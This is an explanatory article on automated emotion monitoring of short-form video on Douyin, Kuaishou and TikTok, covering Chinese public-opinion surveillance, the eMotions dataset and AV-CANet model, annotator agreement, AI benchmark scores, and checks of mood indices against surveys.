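# Automated monitoring of public emotion on social video platforms: surveillance, censorship and the steering of opinion

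## What it means to monitor public emotion in online video

Automated monitoring of public emotion uses software to label the emotions expressed in online posts and combines those labels to estimate how a population, or part of one, feels. The posts can be text, images or short-form videos. These videos mostly run for less than a minute or two, and viewers see them in the feeds of apps such as Kuaishou, TikTok and Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in mainland China. Businesses use monitoring to track what customers say about their brands. Governments use it to follow opinion about officials and policies and to detect unrest early, and some also use it to decide which posts to remove or promote.

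Much of the public record on this monitoring comes from China, where officials call it *yuqing* monitoring, usually translated as public opinion monitoring. ChinaFile's *Message Control* examined some 3,100 procurement notices from 2007 to 2020 and found buyers ranging from propaganda departments to hospitals, tax offices and traffic police.

### From one clip to a mood index

Monitoring has four steps: collect videos and comments, infer a label for each, add up the labels, and act on the result. In an invented example, a furniture factory in an inland Chinese town closes, and a laid-off worker posts a 40-second clip on Douyin. It shows a padlocked gate and people carrying out their belongings. The worker explains in a flat voice that the notice came on Friday. A pop ballad plays in the background, text on the screen reads "nineteen years", and the caption names the town. Within a day the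 clip has 2,000 comments.

Someone outside the company would probably find this clip by keyword search. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Short-Video Diplomacy*, used this method to study what Douyin and TikTok users say about China and the United States. They expanded their search terms from ten to 40, ran a crawler for 20 hours a day over about three weeks, and routed their Chinese requests through several regions because the app adjusts its results to the user's location. After cleaning, they had 4,040 videos and 338,209 comments. This step removed comments that consisted only of emojis or punctuation, so it would have removed any comment under the factory clip that contained only crying faces. A crawler also misses whatever the platform has already deleted.

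Software then labels each comment. Wei and colleagues gave a large language model written instructions for sorting comments into positive, negative and neutral, and compared its labels with human ones on 1,000 Chinese and 1,000 American comments. The best set-up matched the human labels on 88.4% of the Chinese comments and 85.9% of the American ones.

Suppose the software labels 1,100 of the factory comments negative, 700 neutral and 200 positive. A simple mood index, meaning a single figure for the emotional state of a group, subtracts the negative share from the positive share:

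(200 − 1,100) / 2,000 = −0.45

An analyst can compute the share of negative comments for every topic, hour or province and track how it changes. Comparing provinces is easy on Douyin because Chinese rules have since April 2022 required platforms to show each commenter's location. In the Chinese comments that Wei and colleagues collected, the negative share ranged from 42.13% in Shaanxi to 51.01% in Hunan.

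Labelling errors do not necessarily cancel out in a large sample. Human annotators marked 40.1% of the Chinese test comments as negative, while the model marked 45.6%, so its errors skewed negative. The published figure for all 211,090 Chinese comments is 45.55% negative, but if the same bias held across the whole set, human annotators would have found a share closer to 40%. A bias that was equal everywhere would not change the ranking of provinces, but dialect and local jokes make it risky to assume the bias is equal.

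Wei and colleagues published the totals and did nothing more with them. A county government with similar figures about the factory could pay the workers, send police to the gate or have the clip taken down.

### What software can extract from a clip

A clip contains faces, speech, tone of voice, music, on-screen text and a caption with hashtags. Viewers add likes, shares, ordinary comments and "bullet comments" that scroll across the picture as it plays, and the platform records how long each of them watched. The platform has all of this data, but outsiders get only part of it. TikTok's research interface, for example, supplies counts of views, likes and comments, but not individual viewers' watch time.

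*Interpreting Multimodal Communication at Scale in Short-Form Video* (Zha and Chang, 2026) shows what two researchers can now do with public data. They downloaded 162,965 TikTok videos about social anxiety and took five evenly spaced frames from each. One program scored the facial expressions in the frames, another transcribed the speech, and a third measured pitch and detected music. A language model labelled the captions, transcripts and images by theme. In a hand check of 200 samples, its labels were right for 90% of captions, 86.5% of transcripts and 83.5% of images, but they were much less accurate for some abstract categories.

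Sentiment in the captions was flat, while the transcripts of the same videos carried much stronger emotion, so monitoring only the captions would have underestimated it. Creators also often lay a song over speech, and Zha and Chang analysed the sound without separating the two. In the factory clip, the ballad would affect any reading of the worker's flat voice. Zha and Chang also grouped neutral and surprised faces under positive affect, which may suit a study of what attracts viewers but would push a mood index upwards.

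### Sentiment, emotion and stance

Sentiment analysis sorts content as positive, negative or neutral. Emotion recognition labels a person or piece of content with an emotion, such as fear or sadness. Stance is whether a post is for or against a given target, and it can differ from the post's sentiment. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide for researchers, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has positive sentiment but a negative stance towards Trump.

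Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, built the first collection of tweets labelled for both stance and sentiment. Knowing a tweet's sentiment helped them predict its stance, but sentiment alone was not enough. Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, reached a similar result on four other topics. Both studies concern text, but there is little reason to expect sentiment to be a better guide to stance in video, where a song or a facial expression can contradict the words.

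Sarcasm can distort the index. Under the factory clip someone writes, "Thank you, leaders, for taking such good care of us." The words are positive, but the comment is against the officials and its writer is probably furious. If 150 of the 200 "positive" comments are sarcastic in this way, the true index is −0.60 instead of −0.45. Baidu, the Chinese search company, sells a content moderation system that leaves satire and coded speech to human reviewers, according to Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

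Emotion monitoring misreads a calm speech against a policy in a different way. An economist who explains in an even voice why the government should have saved the factory will register as neutral, even though she clearly opposes the government's decision. Such cases are common in politics. According to *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), neutral content dominates even openly activist sources, because so much political posting consists of reports and updates. The same study notes that a message of grief over civilian deaths has negative sentiment but could come from either side.

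An agency that wants to find opponents needs to know people's stance, and methods for inferring stance often use more than the post itself. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), a survey of the field, describes systems that also use a person's profile, behaviour and connections, so the resulting label describes the person as much as the comment.

### Expressed, evoked and felt emotion

The emotion of a video can mean at least three things: the emotion the clip displays, the emotion it stirs in viewers, and the emotion a particular person experiences. These can differ when, for example, a clip sets a cheerful song over footage of a flood. Viewers may feel dread, or disgust at whoever posted it, while that person may have meant a bitter joke or picked a popular tune without much thought. Builders of training data sometimes avoid such cases. *eMotions* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a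 dataset of labelled clips, left out videos whose emotion was ambiguous or shifting.

The emotion a person shows in a video can be completely different from the emotion the video evokes in viewers. *Corpus Development for Affective Video Indexing* (2012) gives the example of a politician on television who is not angry but whose remark angers viewers. One way to study what viewers feel is to film their reactions. *EEV* (2020) drew on public videos that come with viewers' reactions and used a model to label the viewers' facial expressions. These expressions are only indirect evidence of what the viewers felt.

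*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the gap can be between the emotions people mark in their own posts and those others read in them. In the experiment, 123 American social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions in each from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Other people and five AI models then labelled the same posts. Their labels were scored using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a labeller misses an emotion the user marked and when the labeller adds one the user did not. Strangers with a different background from the user scored 0.28, people of the same age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and the models scored 0.40. The long list makes this a hard test, and sorting posts into positive, negative and neutral would be easier. The posts were text and images, not video. Users also marked what they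 believed their posts expressed, so even their own labels may not capture all they felt.

For the factory clip, software has access to a flat voice, a sad song and a set of comments. Any claim about what the worker feels, or about the mood of viewers who didn't comment, is a guess. A long watch time could mean that a viewer felt sympathy or that they left the phone running on a table. A figure for "the public" also requires generalizing from people who comment to people in general. Wei and colleagues warn that commenters may not represent even the app's users, and cite earlier research in which men commented more than women.

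### What the readings are for, and who uses them

A county office could use its reading of the factory comments to follow opinion. It might learn that most of the anger is about three months of unpaid wages, and pay those wages. It could also set up an early warning, an alert that protest is likely to grow, triggered by an increase in comments about gathering at the gate. It could suppress discussion by having the clip deleted or the comments closed. Or it could steer opinion by flooding the thread with friendly comments or promoting clips about a job fair.

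These uses overlap. In 2017 the traffic police of Lanzhou, a city in northwestern China, described a system that would both steer opinion and suppress criticism by answering negative posts automatically and up-voting other content until the criticism was no longer visible. The uses can also conflict, since an office that deletes every complaint loses its source of information. Ong (2026), in *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance*, describes private firms in China that let some discussion continue while stopping the rest.

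Emotion labels are only one part of monitoring public emotion. A 2018 Chinese notice examined by ChinaFile listed five triggers for an early warning, none of which requires software to recognise an emotion: heavy reposting, preset keywords, posts by influential accounts, activity on websites with a history of trouble, and sensitive anniversaries.

The actors differ in their access to data and their power to act. A state agency has authority but often no direct access to a platform's data, so it may hire a contractor to crawl public posts and write reports. Some agencies also have less authority than others. China's tax administration, for example, wanted its contractor to gather links to damaging posts so it could ask the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission to help delete them.

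Platforms hold the data and control the feed. In China they also have a legal duty to police their users, and Ryan and colleagues describe compliance teams that watch dashboards for spikes in sentiment and possible "public opinion incidents", the official term for online anger that spreads widely enough to require a response. Platforms there also adjust the recommender, the algorithm that chooses and orders what each user sees, to demote dissent and favour "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting content in line with its values. Platforms in any country may also measure reactions for their own ends, such as keeping people watching. Researchers can measure reactions and publish their findings, but they cannot change the feed unless a platform cooperates.

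### When research becomes part of a programme

Projects that use the same technique can differ in their purpose and in their power over users. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of videos on Douyin and Kwai that may harm teenagers, uses a language model to sort comments into positive, negative and neutral. A censorship office could use nearly the same instructions, but the researchers aim to expose a danger to children and cannot punish commenters or remove posts.

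Research becomes surveillance when collection is continuous, labels are attached to accounts or places, and results go promptly to someone with the power to act. Ryan and colleagues describe a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that has announced plans to make this shift. China's Ministry of Education established it in 2023. Its researchers extract features from text, pictures, emoticons and videos in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and its stated goal is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" with functions for early warning and decision-making. The laboratory's website is good evidence of its intent but little evidence of whether the platform works. Agencies can also adopt published datasets and models for surveillance without the knowledge of the people who made them.

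### How far the public evidence reaches

Procurement notices show what officials wanted to buy, when, and sometimes what standard they set. One Beijing district required early warnings to be at least 80% accurate, but this doesn't show that the system it bought met the requirement. Another, Yanqing, sought a system for audio and video in 2019 and noted that such material was still relatively hard to process. The most sensitive buyers are mostly missing from these records because military and intelligence units typically do not publish details of their purchases, as Ohlberg (2026) notes in *Outsourcing Influence*. Vendors' websites fill some gaps, but vendors have an incentive to overstate what their products can do. Leaked files are more candid. Those from GoLaxy, a Beijing monitoring company, describe its difficulties as well as its ambitions, but they cover only one firm.

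AI companies have recently added another source, the requests their users type. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan TikTok, YouTube and other platforms for political and religious content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI could not verify that any Chinese agency had used it. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports on accounts, probably Chinese, that asked for a concept for a system that would scrape posts by "key persons", download videos for large-scale analysis and send out risk notifications. This would apply nearly the whole four-step chain to video, but it is only a plan, and OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

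Experiments give firmer answers to narrower questions. Researchers who alter only some people's feeds can measure the effect, but only for that platform and period. Laws and court rulings show what an agency or company must or may not do, but not how far it complies. Direct observation of a working government system is rare, and Ryan and colleagues call their own evidence on the monitoring of China's minorities "necessarily partial".

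## How software labels the emotion of a short video: the eMotions dataset

Programs that label emotion in video are trained mostly on clips that people have already labelled. One such collection is eMotions, which Wu and colleagues described in August 2025 along with AV-CANet, a model they trained on it. The dataset contains 27,996 videos totalling about 198 hours, with 12,395 from Douyin, 8,264 from Kuaishou and 7,337 from TikTok. Each video has one of six labels: excitation, fear, neutral, relaxation, sadness or tension.

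The six classes do not include anger. Wu and colleagues credit them to the psychologist Robert Plutchik, whose best-known scheme has eight basic emotions, including anger. They chose these six because the boundaries between them seemed clearer. An angry clip would probably be labeled as tension, along with clips that are merely suspenseful, so an office that wanted warning of a protest could not directly measure the emotion it cared about most.

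### Collecting the clips

Wu and colleagues started from trending topics and from selected groups of users. Their crawler opened each page in an automated browser, sent a false browser identification to look like an ordinary visitor, and saved the video with its title and other metadata. They then searched the metadata for new keywords to use in the next round. The collection spans 45 months, and its subjects range from dancing and photography to COVID-19 and floods. Because the search followed trends, the dataset represents videos that had become popular and, on the Chinese apps, that moderators had left online.

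The raw collection had 33,577 videos. Wu and colleagues removed duplicates, broken files and videos containing racial discrimination, violence or pornography, to limit bias in models trained on the rest. Excluding violent videos may also have removed footage of clashes with police, which a monitoring office would want to classify.

eMotions is also tidier than a real feed because it leaves out clips with ambiguous or shifting emotions, so that each clip can have a single label. In *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) divided 15,087 clips at the points where a viewer's emotion was likely to change. The clips lasted only 14.3 seconds on average but yielded 36,908 segments, or between two and three per clip. In one example, a person grabs a rope, swings out of a tree and crashes into the mud within about eight seconds, and the labels change from interest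 to surprise to empathic pain.

AI models proposed the segment boundaries and emotions in that dataset, and other AI models checked them, so the number of segments is approximate. Wu and colleagues lost only 17% of their raw videos to all causes combined. They must have used a looser definition of a change, and some of the clips they kept probably contain more than one emotion.

### How the annotators voted

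The twelve annotators first had to score at least 90 on a labelling test. Wu and colleagues then assigned them to three groups, each with a leader, using a weighted score that gave 40% to work experience, 30% to a test of emotional intelligence and 10% each to education, cultural background and leadership.

In a trial, the groups of annotators relabelled samples of one another's clips, and only 52% to 55% of the individual labels matched the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues spent two weeks swapping the most and least consistent annotators between groups, which raised the match rate to 55% or 56%.

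For the final labels, three annotators watched each clip and chose, from 62 adjectives, the one that best matched their own feelings. The software converted each adjective into one of the six classes, and two matching votes decided the label. If all three annotators disagreed, the group's leader cast a fourth vote. If there was still no majority, another leader cast a fifth. An outside expert labeled the clips that remained undecided.

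Wu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that raters would reach by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of annotators who agree, and Pₑ is the share who would agree if everyone guessed in proportion to the size of the classes. The result was just above 0.45, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

Class sizes help to translate that figure into something more concrete. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Emotion Analysis in Short-form Videos*, an earlier version of the work, counted 11,739 clips of excitation and 8,795 neutral ones, which together make up 73% of the dataset. With classes this uneven, guessing alone would produce agreement on about 29% of clips. A kappa of 0.45 then means that two annotators watching the same clip chose the same class about 61% of the time. (This estimate assumes that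 individual votes were spread across the classes in the same way as the final labels.)

Other teams get similar results. *EmoVid* (2025), another dataset of emotional videos, reports a kappa of 0.37. In *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (Ancis, Fire and Tarshish, 2026), two experts with doctoral-level training in psychology answered six yes-or-no questions about TikTok videos, such as whether the creator was using humour. Their agreement averaged 0.42 on a related version of kappa, and an AI model agreed with them almost as well, at 0.40.

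Two annotators can disagree without either being wrong, since a clip of a flood can make one person tense and another sad. But under the voting procedure, a clip that two of the three annotators call sad gets the same label as one that all three call sad, so a model trained on the labels can't distinguish the two.

### How AV-CANet works

AV-CANet analyzes both the images and the sound of a video. It splits each video into 16 segments and takes eight consecutive frames from each, so it uses 128 frames out of an average of about 800. It shrinks the frames and crops them to squares 112 pixels wide. A video transformer, a neural network that relates each patch of a frame to other patches in the same frame and in other frames, then turns each segment into a list of numbers that describes it.

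A separate network processes the sound. The software reduces the soundtrack to 32 coefficients that describe the quality of the sound from moment to moment, cuts the result into 16 pieces, and feeds them to ResNet34, a network originally designed for images. The output can reflect a shout or a slow ballad, but the software does not transcribe what anyone says.

AV-CANet combines the two streams through attention, a calculation in which each piece takes in information from the other pieces that are most relevant to it:

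Attention(q, k, v) = softmax(q·kᵀ / √d) · v

The query q comes from the piece the network is updating. The keys k and values v come from the pieces it might draw on, and d is the length of the keys. Multiplying q by k scores how relevant each piece is, and softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. In cross-modal attention, the query comes from the pictures and the keys and values come from the sound, or the other way round. In the factory clip, for example, the network could use information about the ballad to update the piece showing the padlocked gate.

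The network does this first within a short window around each piece and then across the whole clip. The short window is meant to handle local conflicts, such as a cheerful song over a sad image, and the wider pass is meant to handle relations between distant moments. AV-CANet then averages over the 16 pieces, joins the picture and sound descriptions end to end (the fusion step), and converts the result into a probability for each of the six classes.

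During training, a loss function measures how wrong these probabilities are, and the software adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The standard choice, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for confusing positive, neutral and negative emotions:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1 + γ·sᵢ) · log pᵢ

N is the number of clips, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the correct class of clip i. The term sᵢ is 1 if the predicted and correct classes differ in polarity (positive, neutral or negative) and 0 if they don't. The size of the extra penalty for a polarity mistake is γ. With γ at 0.7, which worked best, the loss is the average of the usual penalty over all clips, except that a mistake in polarity counts 1.7 times as much. Suppose the model gives sadness a probability of 0.3 for a sad clip. The loss for that clip is 1.20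 if the model's top guess is tension, which is also negative, and 2.05 if its top guess is excitation.

These refinements raised accuracy on the full dataset only slightly, from 65.98% without the attention stages that combine picture and sound to 67.48% with them, and to 67.79% with the polarity penalty as well. AV-CANet's lack of text input is a bigger limitation. From the factory clip, it would pick up the gate, the flat voice and the ballad, but miss the caption, the words "nineteen years" and everything the worker says about losing the job. Wu and colleagues mention on-screen text as a direction for future work.

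### What the accuracy figures mean

Wu and colleagues trained AV-CANet on 80% of the dataset and tested it on the other 20%, roughly 5,600 clips. The model chose the same label as the annotators' vote for 67.79% of these clips. A program that always answered "excitation" would have done so for about 42%.

Performance varied widely between classes. The last column of the table gives recall, the share of clips in a class that the model identified correctly.

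| Class | Clips | Share of dataset | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation | 11,739 | 41.9% | 80.24% |
| Neutral | 8,795 | 31.4% | 63.39% |
| Relaxation | 2,214 | 7.9% | 63.43% |
| Tension | 2,204 | 7.9% | 40.14% |
| Sadness | 2,090 | 7.5% | 54.07% |
| Fear | 954 | 3.4% | 59.16% |

The model missed around 260 of the about 440 tense clips in the test, and errors like these carry over into any total for a population. Recall depends heavily on the mix of clips. On a variant of the dataset with far fewer excited and neutral clips, recall for tension rose to 63.53%, while recall for excitation fell to 67.03%. A monitoring office could catch more tense clips in the same way, but it would also get more false alarms.

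Some of the misses are debatable, because the model may have given the label chosen by an annotator whom the other two outvoted. But the test clips came from the same collection as the training clips, which usually raises a model's score. Wu and colleagues found that models first trained on any of four older emotion datasets, made up of web videos, music videos or laboratory recordings, did slightly worse on short videos than a model first trained on ordinary photographs. A model trained on eMotions might likewise do badly on videos from another country or videos that follow next year's trends.

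### Where current models stand

Wu and colleagues also tested four general multimodal models, which process several kinds of input such as images and text, on a 5,000-video test variant of eMotions. These models scored between 49.06% (LLaVA) and 56.02% (Video-LLaMA), while AV-CANet scored 67.00%. AV-CANet had the advantage of training on eMotions labels, and the four general models date from 2023. Researchers have since tested much stronger models, but on different videos and with different labels, so those scores can't be compared directly with AV-CANet's.

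In *E³mo-Bench*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos. On questions about a single video, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 70.44% for the emotions people in the video express and 66.95% for the emotions the video evokes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.32% and 63.39%. Random guessing would have scored about 40%. No model reached 55% on questions that required comparing two videos.

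GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage in these scores because it helped draft the emotion labels, which people then checked. Gao and colleagues also used face detection to sort the videos into "expressed" and "evoked", so the gap between the expressed and evoked scores partly reflects whether a face was visible. Both GPT-5.4 and Claude worked without the sound.

*EmoS* (2026) tested models on 800 samples whose labels were especially certain. Google's Gemini-3 got 61.1% of them right and Alibaba's Qwen-3 got 58.0%. Further training raised Qwen-3's score to 70.3%. Gemini-3 found 77% of the samples labelled angry, but a third of the samples it called angry were not labelled that way.

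Results are much worse when the task is more specific. Zhang and colleagues asked models to divide a clip into phases and choose one of 27 emotions for each. An answer counted as correct only if the emotion was right and the timing roughly matched. The best off-the-shelf model they tested scored 17.9%. Training on the dataset raised a smaller model's score from 15.0% to 28.6%.

Reading viewers' reactions is also hard. In *ReactionBench*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a recording of someone reacting to a video and asked which of four moments in the video the person was watching. The best model was right 50.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Swapping in a different reaction made no detectable difference to GPT-5's results, which suggests it was barely using the reaction. The recordings came from a few online creators who react for an audience, and ordinary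 viewers would presumably give a model even less information.

The models in these tests were right about 60% to 70% of the time when there were only a few classes or the examples were clear-cut. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures may understate what is possible today. But better models can't remove the disagreement among the people who supply the labels. When annotators disagree this much, a score close to 100% would mostly show that a model had learned one group's labeling habits.

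### Affiliations, funding and permitted uses

Most of the twelve people who wrote the 2025 paper work at universities in China (Xi'an Jiaotong, Fudan, Zhengzhou, Northwestern Polytechnical and the University of Science and Technology of China) or abroad (Toronto, Klagenfurt and Cardiff). Dingkang Yang, one of two authors credited with equal contributions, lists both Fudan and ByteDance, the owner of Douyin. Another author works at Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, and one works at Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute in Hangzhou. The Zhejiang Provincial Natural Science Foundation funded the research.

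The affiliation shows that someone employed by Douyin's owner knows how to build this kind of system. It does not show that ByteDance commissioned the dataset, supplied the videos or uses the model. The researchers scraped Douyin from outside with a disguised crawler, which they would hardly have needed if they had access to the company's servers. The earlier version of the work already included all 27,996 videos and listed nobody from ByteDance. The grant is also weak evidence of government direction, because provincial science foundations in China fund a lot of ordinary academic research.

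Wu and colleagues name opinion mining, dialogue systems and healthcare as applications. For opinion mining, they cite a 2012 article about modelling and forecasting political opinions on the web. In the main text, they don't discuss misuse, and they mention ethics only in connection with removing offensive videos to reduce bias.

In the earlier version, Wu and colleagues say they followed ethical considerations on collection, privacy and data protection, and they restrict the dataset to academic research. They rule out its use in commercial software but don't mention policing or censorship. By contrast, the licence that Tongji University attaches to EmVidCap, another video dataset, forbids military applications and "governmental systems used in public space". Any of these terms may be hard to enforce. A listing on AlphaNeural points to a copy of eMotions on Hugging Face, a public platform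 for sharing datasets and models.

### Can a label reveal what someone feels?

The best-known objection to emotion recognition comes from Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), who reviewed more than 1,000 studies in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but not reliably. By Barrett's summary of the evidence, people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl for other reasons, such as when concentrating, and expressions vary between cultures and situations. A program that detected every scowl would still miss most anger and would mislabel some concentration as anger.

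The objection applies directly to software that converts facial muscle movements into seven emotions, like the program Zha and Chang ran on TikTok videos. It applies less directly to AV-CANet, which labels a whole clip, even when no face appears in it.

Defenders of content labels can reply that a label only has to predict what viewers report feeling. Wu and colleagues define their task this way. They want to know which emotions a video evokes, so they asked annotators about their own feelings. *MVIndEmo*, a dataset of TikTok videos, is also meant to capture evoked emotions. Zha and Chang offer some support for the reply. They found that facial expressions predicted a video's view count better than the sentiment of its text did, and a creator's smile may attract viewers even if it is fake.

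This seems right as a defence of content labels. Anyone can test such a label by showing the clip to people and asking them how they feel. It is less clear whether the eMotions labels would pass that test, since they record the feelings of twelve trained annotators, whom the researchers selected partly for emotional intelligence and who may not represent the apps' hundreds of millions of users.

The reply fails when someone uses the label to judge the person who posted the clip. Suppose AV-CANet correctly labels the factory clip "sadness", meaning that most annotators would have felt sad while watching it. An official who concludes that the worker is in despair is inferring the worker's emotion from the viewers', and the objection from Barrett and colleagues applies in full. The evidence is arguably weaker than a scowl, because the label may depend mainly on the ballad. An official who concludes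 that the worker wanted to spread gloom is claiming to know the worker's intent, which nobody measured. A journalist reporting on the closure, or a loyal employee thanking the company for nineteen good years, could have posted a clip with the same label.

Errors also matter more when the label is attached to a person. A researcher who wants a total can label a sample by hand, estimate how often the software is wrong and correct the figure, but this method can't correct the label on a single account. If a third of the posts that a model labels angry are not, as with Gemini-3 in *EmoS*, a list of 300 "angry" users would include about 100 who don't belong there, with no way to tell from the list which ones.

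An agency that treats the labels only as leads could have staff check each one and throw out the obvious mistakes. But a reviewer who has only the clip is in no better position than the software to know what the worker felt. Even the trained and screened eMotions annotators chose the same class only about 61% of the time, and they were describing their own reactions.

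## National mood readings checked against surveys

A mood index can still be accurate when many labels are wrong, if the mistakes in each direction roughly balance. They do not always balance, and the model that labelled the Douyin comments on China and the United States was biased towards negative labels. A constant bias matters little for tracking changes over time, because the index still rises and falls with the real mood. It matters much more if the bias differs between places or shifts from one month to the next.

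Researchers can test an index by comparing it with surveys that ask people how they feel. The most thorough comparisons come from Austria, Britain and the United States, and all of them use text.

### Following one country over time

*Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2022) reports a study conducted with the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. For 20 days in November 2020, the newspaper asked readers on its website whether they had a positive or negative feeling about the previous day. The researchers compared the 268,128 answers with the sentiment of 452,013 posts in the newspaper's forum. They measured sentiment with two programs, one that counted words from lists of positive and negative terms and a neural network trained on labelled German text. They then averaged the two results and smoothed the average over three days.

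The index and the survey had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is none. The index also explained about 70% of the variation in day-to-day changes.

The team then repeated the test on 515,187 Austrian tweets, using a method they had registered in advance, and found a correlation of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.84). The correlation rose to 0.90 when they included larger accounts and assumed that Twitter lagged the survey by a day, but they had not planned either adjustment, so 0.63 is the safer figure.

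The twenty smoothed days contain only about seven separate three-day periods. They also fell during a lockdown, when the same news could affect everyone's mood at once. The 0.93 figure applies to the readers of one newspaper rather than to Austria as a whole.

Negative language was harder to measure than positive language. On the forum, the negative word list had almost no correlation with the survey (0.03), although it worked on Twitter. Pellert and colleagues noticed that forum users wrote more in Austrian dialect than Twitter users, and suggest that people may swear and complain in words the list lacks.

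Garcia, Pellert and colleagues ran a longer test in Britain, described in *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (2021). They compared more than 1.5 billion tweets, posted over two years from mid-2019, with weekly YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people. Men had posted 63.9% of the tweets whose author's gender was known, so they calculated each emotion separately for men and women and averaged the two. They examined the data up to October 2020 and registered a prediction that the correlations between tweets and surveys would hold afterwards.

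| Survey answer | Word list, to Oct 2020 | Word list, after | Trained classifier, to Oct 2020 | Trained classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Sadness in tweets tracked the survey well throughout. Fear tracked it well at first, probably helped by a huge spike at the start of the pandemic, but the classifier's correlation later fell until it was indistinguishable from zero. Word lists failed to track happiness. Garcia and colleagues also counted tweets in which people named their own emotion, as in "I am sad". Those counts followed the survey fairly well for frustration, stress and boredom, but not for contentment or apathy, which people seldom tweet about.

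These correlations are respectable. Garcia and colleagues point out that two series of weekly American polls in 2020 correlated with each other at only 0.66 for Joe Biden's support and 0.53 for Donald Trump's. But they note that researchers have found it harder to track public opinion through sentiment than to track emotion, and most monitoring offices want to know about opinion.

Twitter users' mood follows the national mood, which is surprising because they are far from typical of the population. One explanation is that they write about other people's feelings as well as their own. Tweets with sad words were 74.9% more likely than other tweets to refer to a third person. If this explanation is right, an index can pick up the mood of people who never post, although it still doesn't show whose mood it is.

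### Comparing one place with another

Results are worse when researchers compare regions. Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, built the well-known "hedonometer" index by asking people to rate more than 10,000 words for happiness and applying the ratings to nearly 4.6 billion tweets. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, tested a version of this word list and several other methods on tweets from 1,208 US counties, comparing the results with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey.

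Counties whose tweets scored as happier on the hedonometer's word list reported lower life satisfaction (a correlation of −0.27). Scores from a widely used list of positive words were also negatively correlated with life satisfaction (−0.21). Much of the problem came from "lol", "love" and "good", which made up about a quarter of the words in tweets that matched the second list. People in poorer and less happy counties used them more. Removing those three words changed that list's correlation with reported happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Some negative-sounding words, such as "frustrating" and "dangerous", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them.

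Jaidka and colleagues then reweighted both samples to match the census by age, gender, income and education. This changed no correlation by more than 0.10, so a more representative sample would not have fixed the problem, which was that the word lists mis-scored regional differences in how people talk.

Machine-learning models did better, with the best one reaching correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. That model was trained on the Gallup answers, so it could extend a survey but not replace one. Most of the correlations also shrank once the researchers controlled for income and education. A model that associates words like "taxes" and "mortgages" with happier counties may be measuring prosperity.

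The same caution applies to the differences between provinces in the Douyin comments that Wei and colleagues collected. Wei and colleagues relate these differences to factors like income and internet access, but regional habits of speech could explain some of them.

Jaidka and colleagues also tried the methods on 2,321 individual Facebook users who had answered the same questions. Even the machine-learning models had correlations below 0.25, so methods that give useful readings for a county can be nearly useless for individual residents.

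### Newer checks, and the gap on video

Modern language models can take context into account, which word lists can't, but comparing places remains difficult. In *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being*, Iacus, Porro and Qi (2026) compared tweets labelled by a language model with the World Values Survey in 30 countries. The correlation was 0.58 for religion but only 0.25 for mental well-being, where the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.58, so there may be no relation. For physical health, which they checked against a European survey, the correlation was 0.50 or 0.23, depending on whether they averaged each country's years together.

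Iacus and colleagues argue that the low figure for mental well-being is not necessarily a failure, because the tweets covered depression and anxiety while the survey asked about happiness, satisfaction and control over one's life. That is fair, but a government that used the tweets instead of the survey would still get a very different ranking. The comparison used about 277 million tweets, so more data would hardly help.

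Distress may be especially hard to label. In *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026), two AI models labelled the same 451 posts. Their agreement was 0.81 for happiness and 0.52 for distress, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement with human judgement "remains unestablished", according to the study.

For video, nobody appears to have published a comparison between a mood index and repeated surveys. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) links TikTok users' viewing to their survey answers, but the survey concerned addiction and the software scored only the videos' written descriptions. In *Enhancing Cryptocurrency Sentiment Analysis with Multimodal Features*, Liu, Mahanti and colleagues (2025) analysed the pictures and sound of TikTok videos and found that the results improved short-term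 forecasts of cryptocurrency prices. Prices are an outside check, but they reflect what traders do, and the sample came from ten top influencers and popular hashtags. In *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026), a study of alarming food videos on TikTok, no human had checked the emotion labels.

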